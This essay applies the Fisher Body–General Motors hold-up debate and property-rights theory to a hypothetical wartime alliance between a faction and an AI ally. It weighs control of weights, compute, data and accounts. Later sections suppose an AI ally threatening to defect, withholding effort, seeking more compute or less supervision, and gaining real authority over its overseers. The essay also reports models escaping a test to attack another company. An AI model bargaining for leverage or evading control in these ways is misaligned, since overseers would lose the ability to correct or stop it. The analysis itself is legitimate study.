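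These terms guarded against hold-up in both directions. Once Fisher had built plants to serve GM, GM could have threatened to buy elsewhere unless Fisher lowered its price. GM's promise of exclusivity removed that threat, and the price formula stopped Fisher from overcharging GM, which could no longer buy elsewhere.

GM owned 60% of Fisher Body's shares but did not control the company. To keep the Fisher brothers cooperative, it had placed its shares in a five-year voting trust that could act only if all four trustees agreed.

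| Fisher Body under the 1919 agreement | GM's side | Fisher's side |
|---|---|---|
| Common shares | 60% | 40%, about half of it the brothers' |
| Trustees of the voting trust | 2 | 2 |
| Board of directors | 7 | 7 |
| Finance committee | 3 | 2 |
| Executive committee, which ran operations | 2 | 5 |

The trust and the brothers' employment contracts both expired on 1 October 1924. The brothers stayed on in return for a stake in GM's stock plan, which they could collect in full only if they remained until 1929. In June 1926 GM bought the other 40% of Fisher Body. By Freeland's figures, it paid $136 million in GM shares for stock with a market value of $92.3 million.

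### Inefficient methods and distant plants

For two decades, the case that Fisher held up GM rested on Fisher's production methods and plant locations. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, argues that Fisher used too much labour and too little machinery, and refused to put its plants next to GM's. The price formula would have rewarded both choices, because Fisher earned an extra 17.6 cents on each dollar it spent on wages or transport but no such addition on a dollar spent on a new plant. The main evidence was testimony that Alfred Sloan, who headed GM at the time, gave nearly thirty years later.

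By 2007 Klein had given up both claims. In *The holdup game*, Richard Brooks finds no evidence that Fisher used wasteful methods. The contract required "the most modern, efficient and economical methods", and the trade press praised Fisher for using them. Brooks is not neutral, since he worked with Coase on the plant locations, but Klein's own later research supports him about the locations. In *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) lists 14 body plants that Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924, 12 of them near GM factories.

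Klein has also changed his account of what Fisher had at risk. In 1988 he pointed to the stamping machines and the dies, the metal forms that shaped panels for particular GM models. He now accepts that GM bought and owned the dies. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber, two of the critics of 2000, argued that Fisher's methods were not specific to GM, because its bodies were still metal sheets on wooden frames. Klein answers that a plant next door to one customer is partly tied to that customer, whatever it makes. That seems right, but it leaves Fisher with less at stake than the original story implied. By owning the dies, GM also protected its most specialised assets seven years before it owned Fisher.

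### The dispute over Flint

In 2000 Klein argued more narrowly that the contract had worked well until 1924 and then broke down because demand surged. GM's output rose by 42% in 1925 and 48% in 1926, while closed cars rose from 43% of industry sales in 1924 to 72% in 1926. Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled in two years.

GM wanted Fisher to build a large plant in Flint, Michigan, beside GM's Buick assembly plant. Fisher preferred to keep making Buick bodies in Detroit and ship them 57 miles. Meanwhile, body shortages forced GM to cut production. According to Klein, Fisher could wait because GM had to buy from it until 1929. Staying in Detroit saved Fisher the cost of a new plant, while GM paid the cost of transport plus 17.6%. In Klein's view, Fisher was holding out for better terms, which it got in 1926 when GM paid a high price for the remaining shares.

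Klein explains the timing with what he calls the self-enforcing range. Partners keep to the spirit of an imperfect contract as long as they would gain less by exploiting it than they would lose if the relationship ended. Suppose Fisher could gain 10 by exploiting GM but would lose future business worth 15. Fisher then has reason to behave well. If a boom raises the gain to 30 but the value of future business only to 25, Fisher does better by exploiting GM. Klein admits that a boom could just as easily raise the value of future business more than the gain. He suggests, without claiming to be certain, that the gain rose more because closed bodies had become so vital that Fisher could now threaten GM's whole business.

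The critics reply that Fisher had ordinary reasons to refuse, and Coase, whom Brooks quotes, called the episode "a normal business dispute". Fisher's Detroit plant was its largest and served other customers, including Chrysler. A plant in Flint would have had guaranteed orders for perhaps three years. After that, GM could have demanded lower prices because the plant would have had no other buyers. Klein accepts that Fisher needed a longer contract before it could safely build, but objects that it used GM's lack of alternatives to demand more in return for agreeing.

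This disagreement is partly about what counts as a hold-up, because Fisher and General Motors had not agreed on who would pay for a plant in Flint. Klein shows that Fisher stood to gain from delay, but his evidence for Fisher's motives is mostly Sloan's later testimony and the incentives in the contract, which is weaker evidence than a recorded demand would be. He also seems to have changed his mind about the payoff. In 2000 he described the purchase of the shares as a large side payment to Fisher, but in a later article he wrote that the 1926 terms gave Fisher no continuing return for its past hold-up.

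Freeland asks why GM did not outvote the Fisher brothers, since the voting trust had expired before the Flint dispute began. He infers that there was no hold-up. Klein is more convincing on this point, because GM owned most of Fisher Body but still could not dictate where it built. Sloan testified that GM "always had to respect the forty percent outstanding interests", and Lawrence Fisher, one of the brothers, testified that Fisher's own managers stayed in control after the trust ended. Brooks, who rejects the hold-up story, also thinks that the minority shareholders would have fought a move to Flint that benefited GM at their expense, unless GM compensated them.

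Freeland also argues that the brothers had little reason to exploit GM once their pay depended on its success, but the size of their holdings suggests otherwise. According to Klein, they owned about 20% of Fisher Body but, through the stock plan, less than 2% of GM. Each dollar that moved from GM to Fisher Body was therefore worth about 20 cents to them and cost them less than 2 cents. However, GM lost less than the full overcharge because it owned 60% of Fisher Body.

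GM had other motives for the merger. Freeland shows that GM had begun to introduce new models every year, so it wanted the same people to design the body and the chassis. It resented Fisher's new plant for Chrysler while GM's own divisions were short of bodies. It also feared that the brothers might sell their shares to a rival, or to Durant, who had lost control of GM and was reportedly trying to regain it. These motives are compatible with a hold-up, but they mean that the merger alone is not evidence of one.

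A formal model gives Klein some support. *Fisher Body revisited* (Roider 2006) adapts the property-rights theory so that the two firms can also sign a supply contract. At first it is best for Fisher to invest, and separate ownership with an exclusive contract gives it the strongest reason to do so. When demand jumps, a new plant becomes far more valuable to GM. GM can then capture more of the return in renegotiation, so Fisher becomes less willing to build. It is then best for GM to own everything and invest for itself. The model reproduces the main events, including the merger and the end of the supply contract, but its Fisher is less an extortionist than an investor that expects to lose part of its return. The model also assumes that the important investment was in plant, and leaves out the brothers' skill.

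### The Chevrolet plants of 1922

Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, moved the hold-up back to 1922, a year when, by his earlier account, the contract was working well. GM had asked Fisher for small body plants next to its Chevrolet assembly plants, a need neither side had foreseen in 1919. Fisher was reluctant, but the companies added six such plants between 1922 and 1924. Fisher financed three, and GM financed the other three and leased them to Fisher.

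Klein argues that this arrangement raised Fisher's profits because the price formula stayed the same. Suppose a plant costs $88 and Fisher spends $50 a year there on wages and other variable costs. The formula adds $8.80 to those costs, a 10% return on the plant. If GM pays for half the plant, Fisher earns the same $8.80 on an outlay of $44, a 20% return, less any rent it owes GM. On Klein's account, Fisher gained by threatening to refuse an efficient investment, then made it once GM had paid its share.

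Brooks objects that the contract did not mention such plants, so Fisher had no clear duty to pay for them. Moving production out of Detroit and Cleveland would also have weakened Fisher's position with other customers, which gave it a reason to ask for compensation. If Fisher turned down an order or could not fill it, the contract let GM buy bodies elsewhere and, in serious cases, build its own plants.

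The surviving papers from 1922 are polite. After touring Fisher's Cleveland plant, GM's chairman, Pierre du Pont, wrote to Fred Fisher that he had begun to understand the company's needs. Minutes of a meeting that July record an agreement that GM should own the new plants, because it would be better for Fisher not to issue more senior securities. Brooks believes there was a real dispute and warns against reading too much into the flat language of minutes. Still, the minutes give a financial reason for the arrangement, and an equal split of six plants could as easily be a fair compromise as the result of a hold-up. Coase thought a hold-up "highly unlikely" but would not rule it out.

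Historians could test the first version of the story by checking where the plants were built, but they can't test this one that way. If Fisher held up GM and the two then bargained efficiently, the plants would end up in the right places, just as they would without a hold-up. To tell whether a hold-up happened, a historian would need to know who each side expected in 1919 would pay. Outsiders would find it equally hard to tell whether a peaceful settlement between a faction and an AI ally involved a hold-up.

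### Was GM really tied to Fisher?

All these versions assume that GM believed it had to keep buying from Fisher. Victor Goldberg argued in 2008 that the contract was unenforceable, because Fisher had not really promised anything in return, and that GM's lawyers must have known this. Benjamin Klein disputed Goldberg's reading of the law in a reply, but also argued that the law was irrelevant because both companies treated the contract as binding. Peter Klein (2008) reprints the abstracts of both papers in *GM-Fisher*.

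The evidence about what the two companies believed favours Benjamin Klein. Sloan testified that GM was "bound by a contract", and in May 1926 Fisher's directors wrote to their shareholders that the contract was still running and had been "exceedingly profitable". Their letter also counts against the claim by the historians Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury that the companies had scrapped the cost-plus formula in 1924. Freeland treats this claim as plausible, but the documents that Chandler and Salsbury cite concern only the Fisher brothers' pay.

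Brooks's point about GM's exit rights weakens the hold-up story more, because those rights were in the contract that GM believed in. The value of those rights depended on whether anyone else could make enough bodies. Klein puts Fisher's share of American closed-body production at 50% in 1919 and 60% by 1926. Other large makers existed, but GM would have struggled to replace Fisher quickly during a boom.

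Whatever happened in 1922 or 1925, the contract shows how preventing one hold-up can make another possible. GM gave up its freedom to buy elsewhere so that Fisher would invest, which left GM with less bargaining power when a question came up that the contract did not cover. Klein gives a simpler example of a family that builds a house on rented land. A long lease stops the landlord from raising the rent once the house is up, but the landlord may still control the water supply or close the road for repairs.

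### What the merger did not buy

Freeland turns the standard story around. He finds no hold-up before the merger, but a clear one after it.

The merger did settle the arguments about plants. Within weeks GM announced a body plant in Flint, which opened that November, and in 1927 Fisher's Detroit plant closed. The brothers became GM employees with no long-term contract. They received about $68 million from the sale, mostly in GM shares. They used the shares as collateral to speculate in stocks and lost almost everything in the Depression. By 1931 they had sold 500,000 GM shares to pay their debts.

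In 1933 the Fisher brothers asked for options to buy 200,000 GM shares at the market price of $40. GM and DuPont refused, though GM increased the brothers' stake in its bonus plan. In March 1934 the brothers announced that they would "leave in a body forthwith" unless something was done. Sloan agreed to options on 100,000 shares. When lawyers advised that neither company could legally grant them, senior executives offered the shares from their own holdings. In a letter that May, William du Pont wrote that most of the executives at the meeting felt the demand "was almost a 'hold up'".

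By then GM had owned every Fisher plant for eight years, but it still did not know how to run the business without the brothers. The brothers had deliberately kept the body division apart from the rest of GM. Sloan had allowed this because he thought they would resent orders but might become loyal if left independent. Large independent body makers had almost disappeared, so GM had fewer other suppliers to turn to. After giving in, GM spread the options over three years to keep four of the brothers working, made the two eldest retire, and took over the division's management so that its own people could learn the business.

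Klein doubts that this was a hold-up. He values the options at about $1.1 million, compared with the roughly $65 million he estimates the brothers received in 1926. They had no contract to break, and they may have needed a new incentive to work hard after losing their GM shares, much as companies reset executives' options after a market crash. He adds that anyone who calls 1934 a hold-up must say the same of 1925, because in both cases the brothers used gaps in a contract to exploit GM's sunk investment.

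The hold-up did happen, though his figures show that it was small. A need for fresh incentives could explain why GM might offer options, but not why six men threatened to walk out together. The 1934 episode is also the best-documented hold-up in the affair, because a letter from the time records both a threat and a concession, and no such letter exists for the Flint dispute.

Freeland goes further and says the merger created the problem, but the evidence for that is weaker. The brothers already had similar leverage in 1924, when their employment contracts were about to expire and both sides feared a break. GM kept them by offering shares, as it did again ten years later. The merger seems to have preserved that leverage, and perhaps increased it by reducing the number of other suppliers.

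The episode contradicts Hart's reading of the case more than it contradicts his theory. Hart had suggested that Fisher's people would depend on GM once it owned the machines they worked with, but the brothers showed that GM's use of the machines also depended on them. The brothers were close to irreplaceable, and Hart's coal-mine example already allows for that case. Klein had expected that a large team of employees would find it too hard to organise a joint walkout. That is reasonable for thousands of workers, but six brothers held the knowledge GM needed.

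### Coal contracts and car seats

Comparing many contracts in the same industry, some with large specific investments and some without, is a better test of the theory than one disputed case from the 1920s. Paul Joskow did this in a 1987 study of contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. A power station built beside a mine and the mine itself depend heavily on each other, while a station that can bring in coal from many places can switch suppliers more easily. Joskow found that buyers and sellers committed for longer, and relied less on repeated bargaining, when specific investments mattered more.

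This is sounder evidence than the Fisher case because it doesn't depend on reading anyone's motives. It suggests that companies see the danger and act to avoid it, but it doesn't show how often hold-ups occur. It is also compatible with Coase's view, since a longer contract is a remedy short of merger. Klein replies that longer contracts are more rigid, so they do more damage when circumstances change. He cites wider research finding that companies are more likely to merge with a supplier, or make the input themselves, when specific investments are large.

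Klein's more recent examples from the car industry show how much the prospect of future business discourages hold-up. Ford made Lear the sole supplier of seats for its 1996 Taurus. When the design needed changes, Lear at one point asked for another $4 million in engineering costs and $70 more per seat, and Ford had little choice but to pay large sums. Japanese car makers used shorter and vaguer contracts with their suppliers, apparently with less trouble, because a supplier that exploited a gap in the contract could expect to lose later orders.

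### From a car maker to an AI ally

A faction could easily repeat GM's bargain. It might persuade a developer to build a specialised military model by promising to use no other model for ten years. If the war ended after two, the developer could comply with the agreement and still charge heavily for anything it did not cover, such as adapting the model to peacetime work. The faction might reserve the right to go elsewhere, as GM did, but that would help only if another developer had a comparable system ready. Buying most of the developer's shares might not help much either if the founders kept control of the committee that decides how to use the weights.

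The comparison is weaker where GM and Fisher relied on institutions that may not survive a war. GM kept to the contract and respected the minority shareholders in a country where courts could enforce the contract and the shareholders' rights. A victorious faction might control the courts and have no other shareholders to answer to. It would be harder to hold to a bad contract than GM was, but others would also have less reason to trust its promises.

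GM could also secure the brothers' cooperation with its own shares, which gave them wealth and a reason to care about the company's future. The equivalent for an AI system is unclear, because the system may be unable to own shares and may want something the faction is unwilling to give it, such as more compute or less supervision.

Neither company could use force. The worst GM faced in 1934 was losing six managers and some of their staff to a competitor, and the worst the Fisher brothers faced was unemployment. A faction could seize a data centre, and a hostile AI system with access to military networks might do serious harm, so if the two sides failed to agree, they could fight instead of separating.

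GM also had no way to copy the Fisher brothers. A faction that obtained an AI ally's weights could run as many copies of the AI as its machines allowed. That would give it far more than GM got with the Fisher plants, unless the copies withheld their effort too.

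## Who can control AI weights, compute and data in practice?

GM could lock the Fisher brothers out of a body plant because a plant stands in one place behind one set of gates. Property-rights theory assumes this power to exclude others. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies the theory to AI and management, and assigns every asset exactly one owner.

The assumption fits some assets in the wartime scenario better than others. A party's fallback depends on what it can use after the alliance ends. Legal title, the recognised right to an asset, therefore matters only as far as someone enforces it. Practical control, the ability to use the asset and shut others out, matters whether or not title is enforced. The same party usually has both title to a factory and practical control of it, but this is often not true of a file.

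### Weights that two sides can hold at once

Training a leading model takes months of engineering, carefully selected data and a great deal of computing, but the result is a file. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, points out that a competitor that steals the file can use, adapt or sell the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The developer still has its own copy but can no longer keep the thief from using the model.

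Model weights are more exposed when a model is in use than when it is being trained. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to happen on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while a deployed model runs on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places. If an army installed the model at every headquarters, there would be many more places where someone could copy the weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but this offers little reassurance in a war. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that places both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from the research institute RAND. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government,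 and a faction that can fight a major war probably has hackers of that kind. The ratings come from two unnamed people, and Faisal's account of them is second-hand.

A partner may be able to copy some of a model's skill without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. A faction that had worked with an AI ally every day for two years would have a large store of outputs to train on.

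In the earlier example of the faction and the AI ally, one side owned the weights, machines and data. If copying instead lets each side expect to keep a full working set, their fallbacks are 6x and 12y, and they choose efforts of x = 8 and y = 16. The alliance then has a net value of 240, compared with 234 if the AI ally owns everything and 216 if the faction does. The ideal is 250. Copying improves investment here because neither side can shut the other out.

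The faction would still have reason to prevent a second set, since its share is 96 with two sets and 128 as sole owner. The calculation also assumes that one side's copy is worth as much when the other side has one too. If a second copy cancelled all the advantage of having the first, the fallbacks would drop to 2x and 4y and the total to 210. For partners who may become rivals for power, the total is probably between 210 and 240.

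Better hardware might make weights more like a factory by tying possession of the weights to possession of the machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses devices that, if they worked, would enforce custody of the weights and could also let states make verifiable commitments about where a model runs and who has access to it.

### Machines, power and the off switch

Compute comes closest to the theory's idea of an asset. This follows from its physical properties, though no study appears to test it for a wartime alliance. A chip busy with one side's model is unavailable to the other side, nobody can copy a data centre quickly, and soldiers can occupy one.

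A data centre needs electricity, cooling, spare parts, passwords and people who know the installation. The power company, the chip supplier and the engineers can each stop it, though none of them can run it alone. A faction that seized the building could switch it off within an hour but might wait weeks for a working service. Seizure is therefore a quicker way to deny compute to an AI ally than to gain the use of it. Even denial may fail if the AI also runs on rented machines in other countries.

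Compute is also less specific than tuned weights, because the same chips can run a different model. If the host and the AI ally fell out, the host could find another tenant, but the AI ally might not find another host after a war that had destroyed data centres.

### Data that stays learned

A faction that gives an AI system two years of radio traffic keeps its own copy but cannot take back the one it gave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists, as one reason bargains over data are so hard to enforce, that the other party can copy the data without being detected.

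They also apply residual control to data, asking who should decide on uses that nobody foresaw. If the firm that holds the data decides, it will tend to pursue such uses even when they harm other people. If the people the data describes decide, they face endless requests for consent. A regulated intermediary avoids both problems but may serve its own interests or those of whoever has captured it. In the scenario, the host, the faction and some outside custodian would hold these three positions respectively.

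Deleting the archive would not remove what a model has learned from it. *Position* (Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov, 2026) notes that trained weights encode patterns from their training data, and that an attacker can sometimes establish whether a record was in the training set or even reconstruct examples. A faction that took back its files but left the tuned weights with the developer would recover only part of its data.

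Old data loses value. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) studies the memories that AI systems build up about how a particular person makes decisions. Copying such a memory costs almost nothing, but keeping it accurate takes continuing effort from both the person and the platform. In the paper's model, part of a person's outlook carries over from one period to the next and the rest is new. If 90% carried over each month, a perfect record from a year ago would have a correlation of only about 0.28 with the person's outlook today.

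The upkeep also creates an incentive problem. Chen and colleagues show that no division of the income can give both contributors the full return on their effort unless money comes in from outside. If the person owns the memory, the platform stops maintaining it, and if the platform owns it, the person stops correcting it. This holds even when everyone knows exactly what the memory contains and where it came from, so better record-keeping would not solve the problem.

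A partner that leaves with a copy of the data no longer receives updates to it. How much that matters depends on what the data records. A record of ammunition stocks is out of date within days, while a record of how a faction's commanders weigh risks could be useful against them for years.

### Accounts and permissions

An AI system with weights, machines and data still needs accounts with permission to read a network, send an order or make a payment. The network's owner grants that permission and can usually cancel it in minutes, so accounts are easier to withdraw than weights, machines or data. These access controls can fail. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #78* how OpenAI models escaped an internal test in July 2026 and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

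Zhang and Xu describe an investment problem involving user accounts, in which a platform can block an AI agent after its user has come to rely on it. They ask whether someone who may do something by hand inside an account may also appoint software to do it. Such a "delegation right" would be narrow. The user could revoke the delegation at any time, the agent would act in the user's name and could do only what the user could, and the platform would keep its servers and data.

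The case for the right depends on who bears the risk. A shopping agent mainly saves its user time, whereas an agent inside a messaging account also reads what other people wrote. Zhang and Xu illustrate the first with a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, and the second with one over WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. A military network is closer to the messaging case, because the people most exposed to a mistake have not agreed to the risk.

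Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. If an agent meets a published standard for security, audit records and user consent, the platform may no longer refuse it merely because it is software. The platform can still shut out an agent that falls short. Certification therefore moves the right to decide from the platform to the user only while the agent meets the standard. Zhang and Xu compare the arrangements in a simulation with invented values.

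| | Ideal | Platform decides | User decides | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider's investment | 1.89 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Total welfare | 10.90 | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 |
| Shortfall from the ideal | – | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

Handing control to the user makes little difference by itself. Most of the improvement under certification comes from the standard. To meet it, the provider must invest heavily, and more than it would choose to for its own benefit, so Zhang and Xu suggest that the scheme may need subsidies or relief from liability. Certification beats both alternatives only within a range covering about 17% of the standards they tried. Standards above that range are too lax to reduce risk much, and those below it cost too much to meet.

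A rule of this kind would let the faction cut off an AI ally only if the ally failed specified tests, rather than whenever the faction liked. The ally would have more reason to adapt to the faction's network, and the faction would still have a way to remove the ally. But the faction would have to accept a certifier it did not control.

### Title and control compared

The table gives the usual position for each asset. The entries on the wartime scenario are inferences, and a particular contract or law could change any of them.

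| Asset | Who usually has legal title | Who has practical control | Can someone copy it? | What the others lose if the holder withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, mainly through contract and secrecy | Anyone with a usable copy and machines to run it | Yes, at little cost | The faction loses the system around which it rebuilt its command, unless it has a copy |
| Compute | The cloud company, developer or state that bought the machines | Whoever holds the site and can keep it supplied and staffed | No | The AI ally cannot run, and the faction waits for other machines |
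| Data | The organisation that collected it, subject to the rights of the people it describes | Everyone with a copy, or with a model trained on it | Yes, often without detection | Mostly the updates, since each side may have kept the old records |
| Accounts and permissions | The network's owner, while the user has only a permission | The administrator who can cancel them | Yes for passwords, but the administrator can change them | The AI ally can advise but not act, and the faction must do the work by hand |

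### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's warning about close supervision draws on their model. In it, a principal can always overrule an agent, but neither knows at first which of several projects is best. Each can spend effort on finding out. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If she does not, she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a guess of her own could be much worse.

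A faction can hold all the formal authority while its AI ally makes most of the decisions. Suppose the faction's staff must choose among war plans. Their preferred plan is worth 100 to them, and the AI ally's preferred plan is worth 70 to them on average. The staff work out the options in 20% of cases and the AI ally in 90%. The staff therefore choose for themselves in 20% of cases and approve the ally's proposal in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The faction's expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 70 = 70.4.

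More checking helps the faction less than expected because closer supervision discourages the AI ally's effort. If the staff triple the share of cases in which they work out the options, from 20% to 60%, and the ally tries as hard as before, the faction's expected value rises to 85.2. If the ally's success rate instead falls from 90% to 50%, the expected value is 74, a gain of only 3.6.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give a subordinate more real authority, and several of them arise in war. Superiors with too much to supervise cannot study each proposal, and urgent decisions leave them no time to do so. A subordinate also gains real authority when several superiors must all agree before they intervene. A coalition of governments would have weak control over the AI ally if all of them had to consent before any could overrule it.

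The model is less reassuring when the agent may be hostile. In the model, it makes sense for the principal to approve a proposal blindly because the agent's favourite project is usually good for her too. A faction that suspected its ally of recommending plans that made the faction more dependent on the ally might do better to refuse, if it could safely do nothing. Aghion and Tirole also find that an agent whose aims differ sharply from the principal's tells her less when she has the formal authority, because she could use what she learns against the agent.

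Real authority can override practical control as well as legal title. A faction might own the data centre, guard it and hold every password, but it could not safely turn anything off if only the AI ally knew which programs kept the air defences working.

### Knowledge that leaves its holder

Who should own an asset depends partly on whether the knowledge needed to use it can be moved. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a headquarters and two local managers, as in a café chain. The managers invest in learning local tastes, headquarters invests in planning, and either side could own assets such as the ovens.

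If knowledge is not an obstacle, whether central ownership is better depends on how much joint direction of the cafés raises the return on a manager's effort and how much of that return she could earn alone with her own oven. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that central ownership is better whenever the multiplier from joint direction exceeds 1 + 3 × the share a manager could earn alone. If that share is 20%, joint direction has to raise the return by more than 60%. The 3 comes from the bargaining rule, which gives what a manager could produce alone three times the weight of what she could produce with headquarters but without the other manager.

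If an oven is useless without knowledge of the neighbourhood that only the manager can have, headquarters gains nothing by taking the oven, because it still needs the manager. But the manager loses her fallback and therefore her reason to keep learning. Local ownership is then better, however valuable coordination might have been. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a version of the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because knowledge is scattered.

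AI weakens that argument by turning what people know into databases and weights. Once headquarters can hold both the knowledge and the physical assets, such as an oven, the comparison is again between coordination and local independence. In an early case, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

Headquarters must also be able to use the knowledge. With ten cafés and managers who could earn 20% alone, coordination has to multiply returns by more than 1.24 if headquarters can handle all ten, but by almost 2.5 if it can handle only five. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity, which would be a second way it favours central ownership. They allow for exceptions where signals are slow or situations are rare, and suggest that AI agents in such cases may need residual control rights of their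 own. A drone out of radio contact would be an example.

An AI ally's skill seems transferable because it is mostly in the weights, which a faction could load onto its own machines. This would favour ownership by whoever coordinates the war, but only if a copy cannot withhold its effort. Distillation shows that a model's skill can be copied without its developer's consent, but it is not evidence about a system that tries to withhold its skill.

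The faction's knowledge may be the more exposed of the two. At the start of the war, its officers know the terrain, the supply routes and which neighbouring commanders keep their word, and the AI ally does not. Each time the officers answer a question or correct a mistake, some of this knowledge enters records or weights. They are then in the position of the café managers after head office has installed its system. Officers who expected this might explain less, which would weaken the alliance during the war.

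### Who keeps what a model learns in use

Copyright law does not decide who owns the learning that the faction's officers supply. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) traces this to an 1879 American ruling that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not extend to the system itself. Weights are like that system because a machine uses them and nobody reads them. Patents suit distinct inventions better than gradual learning, and trade-secret law protects a firm only while it keeps the secret.

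Vendors have filled the gap with contracts. McCabe, who spent twenty years negotiating technology deals for large firms, shows how several ordinary clauses work together:

- The contract describes the system as a service, so the customer buys the use of it and no part of the system itself.
- It defines the customer's output as the text or image that comes back, which leaves out anything the system learned on the way.
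- It reserves to the vendor every right that it does not expressly grant.
- It gives the vendor all improvements, including those that came from the customer's corrections.
- It forbids the customer to take the system apart or to train a competing model on its outputs.

Big customers can negotiate the price but seldom these terms. A customer that moves to a rival vendor starts again from baseline performance, while the old vendor keeps the benefit of the customer's corrections. Those corrections are a relationship-specific investment, and the contract assigns the result to the vendor in advance. McCabe wants courts to examine such clauses more closely when they create exclusive rights that copyright law deliberately withholds. His essay analyses contract terms, so it does not show how much any vendor learns from one customer.

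The clause on reserved rights matters most for hold-up because it gives the developer residual control over everything the contract leaves open. A faction that signed standard terms in the first week of a war might find that two years of its officers' corrections belonged to the developer. Although a state has more bargaining power than a business customer, a state under attack has less time to negotiate.

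Bergemann and colleagues propose nearly the opposite rule, under which whoever owns the private data also owns any weights trained on it. Their model contract grew out of a project in which university researchers wanted to train an AI negotiator on a marketplace company's records, and lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts over several months. The contract lets the university use the weights for research and publish the design, the code and the untrained model. If the project starts from a public model, that model stays public and the company owns the fine-tuned version.

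Under that rule, the faction would own the tuned weights. But the developer's original model is usually private too, so the tuned file would contain both sides' most valuable property, and neither side could remove its own part. A rule that assigns ownership by who supplied the data cannot settle a dispute in which both sides supplied data.

In both kinds of contract, the party whose machines do the training ends up as the legal owner. The marketplace confines training to its own servers, and the vendors confine learning to their own service. This may be partly because a company can enforce a claim to weights that stay on its premises. If the pattern held in wartime, where the tuning happened could matter more to the faction than how the ownership clause was worded.

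### What each asset is worth alone

Hart and Moore's advice to keep a lock and its key together applies to weights and compute, but compute can keep more of its value when the two are separated. Suppose a working system is worth 100, and one side holds only the tuned weights while the other holds only the machines. The weights earn nothing without machines, but the machines can still run a freely available model worth 40. If the two sides combine what they hold and split the extra 60 equally, the machines' owner gets 70 and the weights' owner gets 30.

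How the two sides divide the 100 depends on what each can replace. If the holder of the weights could rent machines elsewhere and clear 50, it would get 55 and the holder of the machines 45. If the holder of the machines obtained a copy of the weights that worked without anyone's help, it would keep the full 100. The holder of the weights cannot copy a data centre, so leaks and thefts of weights strengthen whoever controls the compute. If the copy withheld its effort, though, the holder of the machines would still get 70 and the holder of the weights 30.

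Data is most valuable when someone can still use it to update a model. An old archive has some value to human analysts, but the holder of fresh data has little to sell if nobody else can run a model that needs it. The weights also slowly lose value without fresh data.

Controlling the accounts also gives the faction an advantage, because the AI ally cannot act on the faction's networks without permission. The networks still work without the ally, though more slowly and with more people. A faction that held both the accounts and the machines would be in a strong position even if the developer kept the only copy of the weights, but how strong would depend on whether its staff could still do the work by hand.

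## How does victory change what each side can demand?

Victory can change which side has more bargaining power even if nobody amends the contract or moves any chips. During the war, the AI ally can threaten to join the rival, and the faction faces defeat if the AI does so. Once the rival surrenders, the AI ally loses that option and the faction can survive the end of the alliance.

In an example with invented figures, the alliance produces 100 a year, in war and in peace. Each side receives what it could get outside the alliance, and the two split the rest evenly. During the war, the AI ally could get 60 by changing sides, while the faction would get nothing on its own. That leaves 40 to share, so the AI ally receives 60 + 20 = 80 and the faction receives 20.

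After the war, each side's share depends on who holds the assets. If the faction has the weights, machines and data, it could get 70 alone and the AI ally could get nothing. They split the remaining 30 evenly, so the faction ends up with 85 and the AI ally with 15. If the AI ally instead has working copies of itself and the compute to run them, it could get 50 alone and the faction could get 10. They split the remaining 40 evenly, so the AI ally ends up with 70 and the faction with 30.

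When the faction holds the assets, victory leaves the AI ally 65 a year worse off. Losing its own alternative accounts for 30 of this, and the faction's stronger position accounts for the other 35. The AI ally would therefore still lose 35 a year if it found another partner as good as the defeated rival.

A peaceful settlement can still leave one side worse off than if the alliance had never existed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes this point about humans and AI in general. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. Suppose the AI ally earned 30 a year from civilian customers before the war, and the war ruined those customers. It would now accept 15 a year, because it would get nothing if the talks failed.

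### Does an alternative help if nobody would take it?

Under the even split, every fallback affects the outcome, however poor it is. Under another rule, the outside option principle, a fallback matters only when it is worth more than an equal share. A party that can expect 50 from the alliance would not leave for 10, so its partner can ignore a threat to do so. It would leave for 60, so its partner must offer 60, but no more.

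| | Fallbacks (AI ally, faction) | Shares with an even split above fallbacks | Shares under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the war | 60, 0 | 80, 20 | 60, 40 |
| After victory, faction holds the assets | 0, 70 | 15, 85 | 30, 70 |
| After victory, AI ally holds copies and compute | 50, 10 | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

In *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, De Meza and Lockwood (1998) explain when each rule applies. If both sides can earn money elsewhere while they negotiate, they split the gain above their fallbacks. If a side must end the negotiations to take its alternative, the outside option principle applies.

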